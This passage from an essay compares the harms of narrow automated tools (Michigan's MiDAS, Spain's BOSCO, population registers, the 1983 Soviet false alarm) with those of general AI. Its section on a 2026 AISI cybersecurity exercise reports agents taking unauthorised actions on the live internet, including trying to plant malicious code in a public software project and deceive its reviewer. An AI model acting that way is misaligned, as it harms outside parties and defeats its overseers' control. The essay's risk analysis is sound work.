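Agreed test cases can show whether a tool applies the rules correctly to the facts it receives, but not whether the facts in real claims are right or whether refusal letters reach claimants. An office therefore also has to check a new tool on live claims, both before it relies on the tool's decisions and for as long as it uses the tool.

### Six checks on live decisions

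The same six checks work for a rule engine, a record match, a statistical score and a language model, because they test the decisions rather than the software.

The office first runs the tool alongside its existing process for a few months. Officials decide every claim as before, without seeing the tool's answers, and someone then examines the claims on which the officials and the tool disagree. This exposes misread rules and missing data before anyone loses money. Officials also make mistakes, so the office has to settle each disagreement from the law and the file. Magesh and colleagues cite findings that 44 per cent of refusals of American food aid were incorrect, and that error rates in the federal workers' compensation system were between 20 and 40 per cent.

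The comparison cannot reveal a mistake that the tool and the officials both make. The office needs an audit to find such mistakes, in which experienced staff decide a random sample of claims again from the original documents. They should not see the tool's decision first, because people who start from a tool's answer tend to keep it, as the tests of British consultation tools suggested. American unemployment agencies already audit a random sample of their eligibility decisions every quarter.

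The office should publish error rates by group, because an average can hide a group for whom the tool fails. Suppose a tool decides 10,000 housing claims and gets 200 wrong, an error rate of 2 per cent. If 100 of those errors fall on the 500 claimants who have worked abroad, the rate is 20 per cent for them and about 1 per cent for everyone else. Rates by sex and nationality matter too, but the people whose cases a tool gets wrong often share an administrative circumstance, such as irregular pay.

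Notifying claimants before penalizing them lets them supply facts that only they have. The letter has to state what the office believes, which records it used and what evidence would refute them, and give the claimant enough time to reply.

An appeal can correct mistakes that the earlier checks miss if the person who hears it can re-examine the evidence and change the result. Speaking to a call-centre worker who can only read out the computer's decision is not an appeal. The office should also trace each successful appeal to its cause, since a faulty rule will have affected people who never complained.

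Finally, the office needs a named official with the authority to suspend the system, an agreed level of error at which to suspend it, and enough staff to handle urgent claims by hand in the meantime. Britain's tax authority halted its child benefit enquiries within weeks of the complaints. An office may be unable to do the same if it has let go everyone who knew the manual process.

### What 300 correct decisions prove

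Suppose auditors check 300 randomly chosen decisions and find no errors. The true error rate could still be about 1 per cent. If exactly 1 per cent of all decisions were wrong, the chance that a random sample of 300 would contain none of them is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

That is just under 5 per cent, so with 95 per cent confidence the office can rule out error rates above about 1 per cent, but not lower ones. In a system that makes a million decisions, an error rate of 1 per cent means 10,000 wrong decisions. In general, if *n* audited cases contain no errors, the highest rate that the office cannot rule out is:

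*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* for large samples

| Cases audited, all correct | Highest error rate not ruled out | Wrong decisions in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 181,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

If the auditors find three errors in 300 decisions, the best estimate of the error rate is 1 per cent, but the true rate could be as high as 2.6 per cent. The sample size depends on the error rate the office wants to rule out and hardly at all on the total number of decisions. A city with 20,000 decisions a year needs almost as large an audit as a country with a million, so thorough checking costs more per decision in small schemes.

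A random sample may also contain few of the decisions that matter most. If the tool refuses 5 per cent of claims, a sample of 300 includes about 15 refusals. Even if all 15 are correct, up to 18 per cent of refusals could be wrong. The office should draw a separate sample of refusals, and one for each group whose error rate it publishes.

A small random audit can find an error that affects many decisions. In the invented housing office, the faulty rule on "living as a couple" affected 500 of the 8,000 automatic decisions. An audit of 50 decisions chosen at random would have had a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of those 500.

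With a rule engine, auditors who find one error in the sample can also find all the others that the same rule caused. A language model's mistakes may have no identifiable common cause, so the office has to rely more on the sample.

### Michigan's automatic fraud accusations

Michigan's unemployment agency operated without most of these checks. From October 2013 it used a system called MiDAS to identify fraud and impose penalties. The system cost $52 million, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024), and the state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked its conclusions.

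MiDAS compared benefit claims with the quarterly wages that employers had reported. The agency often spread those wages evenly across the quarter, much as Robodebt did with annual income, so people who had lost a job partway through appeared to have earned unreported wages while claiming benefits.

In a federal lawsuit summarised in Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), claimants alleged that MiDAS sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to their online accounts, many of them dormant, without an email, letter or telephone call to alert them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the agency's decision rules required a finding of fraud whenever a claimant failed to respond. The court later found that the forms did not adequately inform people that they were accused of fraud. According to the lawsuit, most claimants learned of the decision only after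 the appeal deadline had passed, and by then the agency was taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Magesh and colleagues report fines of up to $100,000.

The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Its figures are in Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| Who made the original finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
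|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these make about 44,000 reversals, or 70 per cent. An earlier, partial review had put the share of wrong findings at 93 per cent, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency reported that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They might have owed a repayment, but not a fraud penalty. Fraud differs from a mistake in intent, which no register records, so a system that compares wages was never suited to making the final finding.

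The lower figure for cases with an investigator suggests that human review helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. But 44 per cent is very high. An investigator who applies the same averaging rule as the computer will reach the same wrong result. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for the reversals in about half of the cases that involved staff. Averaged wages accounted for 72 per cent of these reversals. In another 15 per cent, the agency had contacted the claimant and obtained new information, and in 7.5 per cent it used information that arrived after the original decision. Proper notice and a longer wait might have prevented many of the errors in these last two groups.

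Appeals corrected few of the mistakes, because only 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7 per cent of the total, had gone through one. An agency that judged its accuracy by the number of successful appeals would have missed nearly all of its errors. A small random audit would have done much better. If 85 per cent of findings are wrong, the chance that five chosen at random are all correct is less than 1 in 10,000. Instead, the computer produced some 1,500 mistaken findings a month by itself until the agency stopped automatic decisions in August 2015.

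After the review, the agency began refunding more than $20.8 million. Claimants had also sued the state, which agreed in October 2022 to pay $20 million. A court gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The group that sued included about 3,000 people (Carr (2024), *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*), far fewer than the roughly 40,000 whom the agency, by its own count, had wrongly accused. The group was smaller because the settlement covered only people from whom the state had taken money without first hearing their side, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). Their claim rested on due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, so it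 did not depend on whether MiDAS was AI.

### When a rule engine counts as AI in Europe

The European Union's AI Act does depend on that classification, because most of its duties apply only to AI systems. The European Commission published draft guidance on the definition in February 2025, days after the definition took effect (Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission issues guidelines on AI system definition in EU AI Act* (2025)). The final version, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), followed in July. The decisive part of the definition is that an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A note to the act excludes software that carries out rules defined only by people.

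This seems to exclude the travel office's four rules. But the Commission also treats expert systems and inference engines as AI, because they draw conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded. Its example is an early medical system that reasons from a patient's symptoms, which describes MYCIN well. Another passage refers to certain "non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ. Applying the guidelines to the tools in earlier sections gives roughly these results:

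| Tool | Is it AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Database search | No | It filters records by fixed criteria |
| Averaging a year's income | No | It follows explicit instructions |
| Rule engine with backward chaining | Probably | It draws conclusions from encoded rules |
| Points score from logistic regression | Unclear | Learning from data counts, but the Commission excludes some long-established statistical methods |
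| Decision trees trained on past cases | Yes | They learn from data |
| Language model | Yes | It learns from data |

A programmer could rewrite the travel-pass rules as one fixed sequence of instructions, without a separate engine. Every applicant would get the same decision as before, but the program would probably no longer count as AI. It would also be harder to read and correct, yet an agency that wanted to avoid the act would have a reason to build it this way. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can settle how the definition applies.

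The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems that meet the definition to face no requirements under the act. The heaviest duties, such as keeping logs and arranging human oversight, apply to high-risk uses, which include deciding who is eligible for public benefits and assigning pupils to schools. Most of the duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses like these and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even without the delay, the duties might not have applied to Gothenburg's placement system, because a program that measures straight lines and sorts children by distance may not meet the definition of AI.

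Outside the law, people use the term "AI" even more loosely. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. One entry, *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands*, classifies the British child benefit match as an AI system because it automatically flagged people from their travel data. The OECD labels this explanation as AI-generated and warns that it is not an official view. Under the Commission's guidelines, searching travel records for long absences looks like ordinary database work. Anyone who uses such a list to compare the harm done by AI and by simpler software first has to check what kind of system each entry describes.

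### Laws that apply to the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies regardless of the technology used. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for explicit consent, for contracts, and for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The word "solely" is the weak point, because an agency can try to avoid the article by having an official confirm each result.

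In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, which calculated the probability that people would repay a loan. SCHUFA argued that the banks made the decisions, but the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a public body that scores people for another body to act on.

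In February 2025 the court ruled on the right to an explanation in the case of an Austrian customer who had been unable to get a mobile phone contract because of a credit score. Tahirí Moreno (2025), in *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública*, notes that people are entitled to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used on their data. Sending them a complex formula is not enough. A rule engine's printed list of reasons comes close to this standard. A language model can write an equally readable explanation, but the office may be unable to confirm that it describes how the model reached its answer.

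Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers technology that assists an official as well as technology that replaces one, so a department cannot escape it by putting an official's name on the computer's result. It names rule-based systems and regression alongside machine learning. Before using a system, a federal department has to complete an impact assessment that places it on one of four levels, based on how serious, lasting and reversible its effects are. The required checks increase with the level, and at the top two levels a person has to make the final decision. The directive is an internal federal policy, so it does not bind the provinces, which run many benefits.

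### BOSCO and access to the source code

A Spanish case tested whether the public may inspect BOSCO, a ministry program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. An electricity company enters the applicant's details, and BOSCO reports only whether the person meets the requirements. If the program cannot complete the check, the company has to reject the application, so missing data count against the applicant.

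The government made everyone who already had the discount register again by the end of 2018. About 1.5 million people then received it, down from 2.4 million, though an estimated 4.5 million qualified. These figures come from *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026) by FSFE, a group that campaigns for open software. They do not measure BOSCO's errors, because the government had also tightened the rules and many people may never have applied. But some refusals were clearly wrong. BOSCO automatically rejected a widowed pensioner whose status entitled her to the discount even if her income was above the limit.

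Civio, a Madrid organisation that investigates public bodies, requested BOSCO's source code in 2018. Spain's transparency council granted it some information about how BOSCO worked but not the code, and two courts upheld the refusal. According to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024), the second court accepted a government report claiming that attackers who knew the code could mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's systems or reach the tax agency's data.

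The Supreme Court ruled for Civio on 11 September 2025. It held that source code is public information, and that a ministry that wants to withhold it must weigh the possible harm against the public interest. Copyright and security do not automatically justify secrecy. In this case, the ministry owned the program, the code contained no personal data, and the decisions affected people who might be unable to pay for electricity. The judges also reasoned that publication could improve security, since officials would take more care and outside experts could find weaknesses. They allowed for restricted access where full publication would do too much harm.

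Tahirí Moreno welcomes the ruling but thinks the judges misunderstood a basic fact about BOSCO. It applies fixed criteria, so anyone can check a refusal by comparing the applicant's circumstances with the regulation. In his view, the serious failures were that applicants received no reasons and no official compared the refusals with the applications. That check was still missing when he wrote. *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, Civio's history of the case, offers some support for his argument. Civio had exposed significant errors in 2019, six years before it won access to the code.

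His argument is more convincing for individuals than for the public. The pensioner could show that her refusal was wrong, but she could not find out how many others the same fault had affected, or whether a later correction had worked. In Gothenburg, Charlotta Kronblad lost her case partly because she had to reconstruct the program from its results. Still, giving reasons with every refusal would have helped applicants years before the code did, and few of them could have read the code.

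Spain's data protection agency has separately penalised the ministry under article 22 because applicants could not obtain human intervention. It did so even though the electricity companies formally issued the refusals. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act also covers BOSCO. Juli Ponce Solé, a law professor, thinks it does. Tahirí Moreno thinks it does not, partly because BOSCO cannot adapt, but under the Commission's guidelines a system can be AI without adapting. The exclusion of systems that follow fixed rules written by people is a better argument for his position.

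The judgment sets a precedent only in Spain. Vink (2026) reports in *Hidden automated decisions for social services* that Civio is preparing to request algorithms used in social security and employment services. The Supreme Court has also agreed to hear a case about a program that the Madrid region uses to draw lots for the boards that examine candidates for public jobs.

### Regulating by technology or by effect

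Robodebt, MiDAS, BOSCO and Gothenburg's placement system all harmed people through fixed rules, simple arithmetic or both. A law that applies only to AI might not cover any of them. Vendors could also market a product as AI but tell regulators it is ordinary software.

Regulating by effect has drawbacks too. Without limits, it could require an impact assessment for every spreadsheet that calculates a pension. Canada reduces this burden by requiring stricter checks when the stakes are higher, but this depends on departments judging the stakes correctly in advance. Michigan's agency might well have misjudged them and described MiDAS as a routine improvement in fraud control.

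Some problems come from the technology itself. A model trained on past decisions can reproduce their bias, a company can change a hosted language model without notice, and a persuasive letter may influence that model's answer. Testing a payment calculator for these problems would waste money. Older laws also cover part of the gap that the AI Act leaves. Spanish officials must give reasons for unfavourable decisions, and Michigan's claimants won their settlement without any law on AI. But the settlement came more than eight years after the automatic decisions ended, which is a strong argument for requiring the checks in advance.

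The duties to give notice, reasons and a real appeal should therefore depend on the effect of the decision, because a family that loses its benefit needs them whether the cause was a neural network or a division by 26. But tests for biased training data or unannounced changes to a model should apply only to systems that can have those faults.

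## Whether narrow tools can do as much harm as general systems

The claim of comparable risk is that narrow tools are as dangerous as general AI, so a society would gain little safety by doing without general AI. Robodebt and MiDAS did serious harm with very simple software, but benefit systems are a poor test of the claim, because even a scheme as cruel as Robodebt falls far short of what people fear most from general AI. Stronger cases involve a population register, a missile-warning system, biological models and surveillance.

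### Six measures of harm

Two systems can both be "dangerous" in ways that have little in common, so it helps to compare them on six separate measures:

- Severity is how badly the harm affects each person, from a late payment to death.
- Number affected is how many people one fault or one misuse reaches.
- Speed is how quickly the harm follows.
- Reversibility is how far anyone can undo it, which is easier with a stopped benefit than with a vote missed because of SAVE.
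- Time to notice is how long the harm continues before someone who could stop it learns of it.
- Scope of action is whether the system can do things outside its task.

Some of these depend on each other. In the invented housing office, the faulty rule on couples produced 500 wrong decisions a year, or about 42 a month. The number of people it harms is roughly:

people harmed = people harmed per month × months until someone stops the system

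The fault will have harmed about 125 people if an audit finds it after three months, and 2,000 if nobody finds it for four years. The harm will also be more severe after four years, because some of those people will have lost their homes.

Scope of action affects all the other measures. The travel office's rule engine can only grant a pass, refuse one or request a fact, so the office can estimate the worst result in advance. It can't do that for a system that can act beyond its task. But a system with very few outputs can still do great harm. A single output from a missile-warning system, for example, could help start a nuclear war.

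### Registers as instruments of persecution

The worst cases did not involve a computer. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) lists ten cases in which officials used population data for major human rights abuses, or tried to build systems that invited such use. Six of the ten are from the Holocaust.

In 1938 H. W. Methorst, the head of the Dutch statistics bureau, reported rapid progress on a register that would follow each person "from cradle to grave". He expected it to simplify municipal administration and help social research. Germany invaded in 1940, and by early 1941 J. L. Lentz, Methorst's successor at the population registration office, had adapted the register to create special registers of Jews and Roma. These special registers and the identity cards linked to them helped the occupiers find people and deport them to the death camps.

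About 73 per cent of the Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with 40 per cent in Belgium and 25 per cent in France. The Dutch population register probably explains only part of this gap, because the three countries also differed in how Germany governed them and in how easily people could hide or escape. A comparison within the Netherlands is more informative. Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere had a lower death rate than Dutch Jews, and Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that many refugees had avoided registration. But the refugees may also have been quicker to go into hiding because they had already fled the Nazis once.

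Rwanda's register also began as an ordinary administrative tool. In the 1930s the Belgian colonial government used it to fix who counted as Hutu and who as Tutsi, categories that had been fairly loose until then. Local offices were still sending monthly population figures by ethnic group to the capital when the genocide began in April 1994, and its perpetrators used the register's information to plan and carry out the killings. The register's exact role was still unclear when Seltzer and Anderson wrote.

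Statistics can endanger people even when they leave out names. Seltzer and Anderson use the term "mesodata" for statistics on areas so small that someone can act on the figures in the field. In early 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the army maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block on the West Coast. A soldier could use such a map to decide which streets to search, and the army used the bureau's help to intern Japanese Americans.

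Seltzer and Anderson found that, in the twentieth-century cases, career opportunism and professional zeal seemed to motivate the officials responsible more than ideology, patriotism or fear did, though they warn that the cases may be unrepresentative. This makes the danger harder to guard against, because governments want to hire officials who take pride in a complete and accurate register.

The surest protection is not to record information that could be used to persecute people. Soon after the war, the Dutch authorities removed religion from both the census and the population register. But an office that doesn't record ethnicity cannot publish error rates by ethnic group, and some minority organisations in the United States and Britain have campaigned for more detailed records to prove discrimination. Confidentiality laws are weaker protection, since a government can suspend them in a crisis,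 as the United States did in both world wars. The Netherlands also deliberately keeps its register decentralised. Estonia's agencies hold their own records too, but the personal code that links these records would help a hostile government combine them.

The harm from a misused register is as severe, widespread and hard to reverse as almost anything people fear from general AI. However, the Dutch register could not act on its own, and officials decided everything that was done with it.

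### The false missile attack of 1983

A narrow system can also fail without being misused. On the night of 26 September 1983, the computer that processed data from Soviet early-warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. The satellite system had entered service nine months earlier. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, but the satellite pictures showed no launch. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, told his superiors that the alarm was false.

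In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) gives three reasons for Petrov's judgement: a surprise attack seemed unlikely even in that tense year, a real one would have involved far more missiles, and the new system was known to be unreliable. The program used none of these as inputs. An investigation later found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

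Podvig considers the danger of nuclear war in the Petrov incident "somewhat exaggerated", although Petrov is usually credited with preventing one. Petrov later recalled refusing to pass the alert to Moscow, according to the Arms Control Association, but in Podvig's account the first alarm seems to have gone up the chain of command automatically, as others had before it, and reached the General Staff. Even if the General Staff had believed it, the country's leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command at that stage, which made it technically possible to transmit a launch order later. Soviet procedure was then to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching anything. Podvig relies largely on memoirs and interviews because hardly any documents are available.

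On 9 November 1979, North America's air defence command reported a Soviet missile attack, and President Carter's national security adviser was about to telephone him when he learned the report was false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* gives the apparent cause as routine testing on an overworked computer system. In January 1978, a Soviet commander showing a radar station to a visiting official ran its computer in training mode without telling headquarters. The simulated attack from China reached the General Staff as a real one, and an army command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the first missile was due to land.

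A low base rate makes such errors almost inevitable. Suppose a real attack came once in a thousand years and the system raised one false alarm a year. Even if the system never missed an attack, only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. An independent source of evidence helps, as it did in record matching. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes four false alarms. In three of them, officers decided not to respond because the satellites showed no sign of a massive attack, but in 1983 the satellites were the source of the error.

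These alarms show that a narrow program can contribute to nuclear war within minutes. They are weaker evidence about narrowness itself, because the danger came from the weapons, while the delay and the people between a warning and a launch provided the protection. If a government removed the delay and launched on warning, the same software would become far more dangerous. Replacing it with a general-purpose model would leave the weapons in place and add a system whose errors are harder to predict.

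### Specialised biological models

Registers and warning systems are old technology, but some newer narrow tools are learned models with great skill in one field. Safety researchers worry most about biology. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that an expert with bad intentions would need only a model with strong biological abilities, not general AI, to create a new biological weapon.

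*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an analysis that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Researchers build these tools for beneficial purposes, such as speeding up discovery and improving public health. But the analysis found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to obtain, so developers were apparently not restricting the riskier tools more than the others.

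The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which 23 per cent of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5 per cent were fully open source, or about one in seven of all the highest-performing tools. The study counted easy access as part of the potential for misuse, so many of the tools it rated as risky would be expected to be open. More troublingly, a second study found safeguards of any kind in only 3 per cent of 375 biological tools.

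These tools show that narrow systems can be dangerous, but they mostly help people who already have considerable skill. A general-purpose model can also explain, plan and correct mistakes for someone without that skill. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports an international expert group's warning that leading AI models are lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, controlled studies suggest that AI systems can help substantially more with weapons development than the internet alone, though larger studies are needed to confirm this. If both kinds of help are real, a specialised model mainly increases what a skilled attacker could do, while a general one also increases the number of people who could attempt an attack.

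General models can be easier to control than narrow tools, because a company that hosts a model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. Nobody can do that with an open biological tool or a general model that someone has already downloaded.

The term "narrow tool" covers both a set of four rules about bus passes and a model trained on the biology of disease. The danger of the second has no bearing on whether a travel office should use the first. If a government forbade its benefits offices to use general-purpose models, the biological risk would not change.

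### Cheap surveillance and lasting dictatorship

More speculatively, narrow AI could make a dictatorship permanent. Dictators have always needed many people to watch, inform on and arrest others, and those people can refuse, leak information or change sides. If software does more of this work, a smaller group can hold on to power, and a group that does not fear being overthrown can treat people worse.

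Suppose a regime needs one informer for every 100 residents, or 100,000 informers in a country of 10 million. If software monitored people's messages and movements, and one official could handle the flags for 10,000 residents, the regime would need only 1,000 officials. These figures are invented, but the direction of the change is plausible. Low precision would matter much less to the regime than it does to a benefits office, because arresting innocent people by mistake still frightens everyone else.

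*Governing AI* (Zysman and Nitzberg, 2020) describes a narrow tool that was already in use. Clearview AI let customers upload a photograph of a stranger and learn who the person was, using a collection of more than three billion images. Over 600 law enforcement agencies had adopted it, with little or no scrutiny. The system did a single task, and its effects depended almost entirely on which agency used it and against whom.

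The argument that narrow tools can do as much harm as general systems is weaker for ruling people than for watching them. A surveillance system can identify everyone at a demonstration, but people still have to arrest and guard the demonstrators, run the courts and keep the power stations working, and those people can refuse orders. Narrow tools could replace some of them, but a regime that wanted to do without nearly all of them would need systems able to do most kinds of work, which is close to the definition of general AI. Cheap surveillance could therefore make a dictatorship more durable, but the most extreme kind of dictatorship, in which a handful of people never lose power, depends more on general systems than on narrow ones.

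Ordinary political defences, such as laws against mass surveillance, work best before a government has built a surveillance system. Moral pressure has ended some entrenched injustices, even when the victims had little power. This history is less reassuring if surveillance lets a regime stop people from organising such pressure.

### What a rule engine cannot do

The argument that narrow tools and general systems pose different kinds of risk starts with what each can do. A rule engine has no aims and cannot change its method. If one that issues residents' passes cannot establish that an applicant is a resident, it refuses the pass or requests more information. It does not look for another way to get the application approved or off the list.

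Some narrow tools are less passive. Zysman and Nitzberg give the example of YouTube's recommendation software, which was trained to keep people watching. It often did so by offering more extreme versions of what they had just seen, so a viewer who started with political rallies could end up with Holocaust denial. No engineer had to choose this method, because it emerged from training. A learned system can therefore do harm that its designers did not plan, although this one only chose videos.

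An agent has a much wider range of actions than a rule engine because it chooses its own steps. This flexibility makes agents useful. If one website is down, an agent can try another, where a rule engine would stop. The same flexibility can lead an agent to act outside the limits its operators had in mind.

### Unauthorised actions in a government test

This happened in July 2026 at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which agents tried to solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations on the live internet. The table separates the runs by model.

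| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person who had to approve it, but that person refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it judged that in several cases an agent had nearly succeeded, and that vigilant people had prevented this where no technical barrier existed.

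The percentages do not estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters to measure the most that the models could do, and it did not tell them to leave outsiders alone. As Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also notes, the agents did not break out of their isolated environment. The runs were not independent either, because most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity and some agents reused what an earlier one had left behind. For a similar reason, the clean record of the other five models is only weak evidence. Even if their 44 runs had been independent, they could not rule out a misbehaviour rate of almost 7 per cent.

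Nobody had instructed the agents to deceive anyone. According to AISI, they acted as they did to complete the task. In some runs, a faulty description made the task look impossible by permitted means, which probably pushed them towards forbidden ones. But an agent also behaved this way in runs where it had the instructions it needed. AISI cannot yet tell when the agents treated the outside world as real and when they treated it as part of the exercise.

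AISI noticed the activity on the morning of 28 July, three days after it began, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. That was much quicker than the response to Robodebt, which continued for years. But AISI has a security team that was watching for unusual traffic, and few benefits offices do. Even AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked, and found the problem through general monitoring. It has since begun to build such a system and to restrict the agents' internet access.

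A public office could limit an agent through the permissions it grants, because what the agent can do depends on those permissions as well as on the model. In a hybrid system, a language model that only copies facts from a letter into a list cannot contact anyone or alter a record. The same model could do both if it had access to the office's email and case files. If told to clear the backlog, it might then close cases that it should have referred to an official.

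Transformer argues that narrow AI is dangerous but concedes that the risk of people losing control of a system depends on general AI. The AISI incident is a small, contained example of what that risk could look like, though it involved models whose generality people still dispute. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* lists abilities that several international initiatives want to treat as "red lines". A specialised model could have some of these abilities, such as helping to produce weapons, but others, such as seeking power or copying itself without permission, require a system that can choose its own actions.

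### Repeated errors and the people who own the tools

Each side relies on a claim that needs qualification. Those who consider narrow tools safer often say that such tools fail predictably. Suppose an audit of 100 decisions out of 10,000 finds five errors. If one faulty rule caused all five, the office can find the remaining errors by checking where that rule was applied, but if they were unrelated mistakes by an AI agent, it would have to re-examine the other 9,900 files.

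Being able to audit a narrow tool's rules is an advantage only for an office that carries out the audit and acts on the result. Until it does, a faulty rule harms everyone it applies to.

General systems can also repeat themselves, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with the spacecraft law. If many offices used the same hosted model, one flaw could affect all of them at once, as a faulty rule can. It would also be as hard to explain as individual mistakes, because no office could trace it to a line of code.

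Those who consider the risks comparable mainly cite registers and surveillance. In these cases, the people who controlled the tools caused the harm, and the tools worked as they wanted. A society could therefore avoid general AI and still face persecution with the help of databases, but general AI could still be worse. An occupying power with a general-purpose model could also search private letters, reconcile registers that use different spellings, and question people in their own language. It would need fewer cooperative officials like Lentz, so fewer people would have the chance to refuse.

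A general system can do much of what narrow tools do and can help people build tools for the rest, as the tax programs written by language models showed. It is therefore usually at least as useful as a narrow one to someone who wants to misuse it. The exceptions are specialised models that outperform general ones in their own field and lack safeguards, as most of the surveyed biological tools did. Agents can also cause harm that nobody, including their owners, wanted.

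### Four cases on the six measures

The table rates each case from 1 (least worrying) to 3 (most worrying). The ratings are judgements about what could plausibly have happened, because ratings based only on actual harm would give the 1983 false alarm the lowest score on every measure.

| Measure | Dutch register under occupation | False alarm of 1983 | Open biological model used by a skilled attacker | Agents in the AISI test |
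|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 3: helped the occupiers to murder people | 3: a launch would have killed vast numbers, though none followed | 3: could contribute to mass death | 2: could have damaged computers and data, but did no known harm |
| Number affected | 3: most of a national minority | 3: whole countries | 3: disease can spread across borders | 2: potentially the users of one software project |
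| Speed | 1: months to adapt the register, years of deportations | 3: minutes | 2: an attacker would still need time and skill | 2: hours to days |
| Reversibility | 3: nobody could undo the deaths | 2: officers could cancel an alarm but not a launch | 3: nobody could recall an outbreak | 1: AISI stopped the runs and helped to remove what the agents had left |
| Time to notice | 2: some refugees saw the danger, but most people registered | 1: the crew doubted the alarm within minutes | 3: perhaps only when people fell ill | 2: three days, with a security team on duty |
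| Scope of action | 1: officials chose every use | 1: it could only raise an alarm | 1: it only answers its user | 3: agents chose actions outside their task |

Adding up the columns would be misleading, because a low rating for speed does not offset mass murder. Scope of action also differs from the other five measures in that it describes the system rather than an event, so a 3 there indicates a risk of future harm.

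The agents' severity rating of 2 is the least certain in the table. It reflects what these agents could reach from a test environment in which people were ready to shut them down. Agents that behaved the same way but had access to a power grid or a payments system would get a 3. The false alarm's reversibility rating depends just as much on the setting. It is a 2 because Soviet procedure required several more decisions before a launch, and it would be a 3 in a country that had connected the alarm directly to its missiles.

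## The case for and against doing without general AI

A society that decides not to build general AI gives up something nobody has yet had, and it has to persuade other societies to do the same. This is a bigger decision than a benefits office declining to use a language model, which loses the office some convenience and can be reversed the next year. Tests on tax returns and school places settle only a small part of the dispute over whether to build general AI. Most of the arguments concern systems that did not exist at the time, though some of the predictions can now be compared with what happened.

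### Tools that recommend and agents that act

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* was that the group seemed to neglect the difference between a tool and an agent. *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions, in which both kinds of system first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. A tool then summarises the result for a person, with the likely consequences and the other good options, while an agent carries out the action.

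Karnofsky's example, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. It planned routes far better than he could, but he could ignore its suggestions or change the settings, and it had no reason to trick him. He thought programmers could separate working out an action from carrying it out in nearly all modern software. He concluded that a very intelligent tool would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent, and could help researchers work out how to build safe agents.

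At the travel office, a program that lists the pass holders who have probably moved away is a tool. If it also cancels their passes, it becomes an agent, and that change might take one line of code.

Critics replied that a person who approves a plan may not understand it. A chess program chooses a move by searching billions of positions, far more than anyone could read. If a system proposed a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure a disease, doctors could not tell from the sequence whether the protein would work. Telling the system to produce plans that people find convincing doesn't solve this, because a convincing plan can be wrong.

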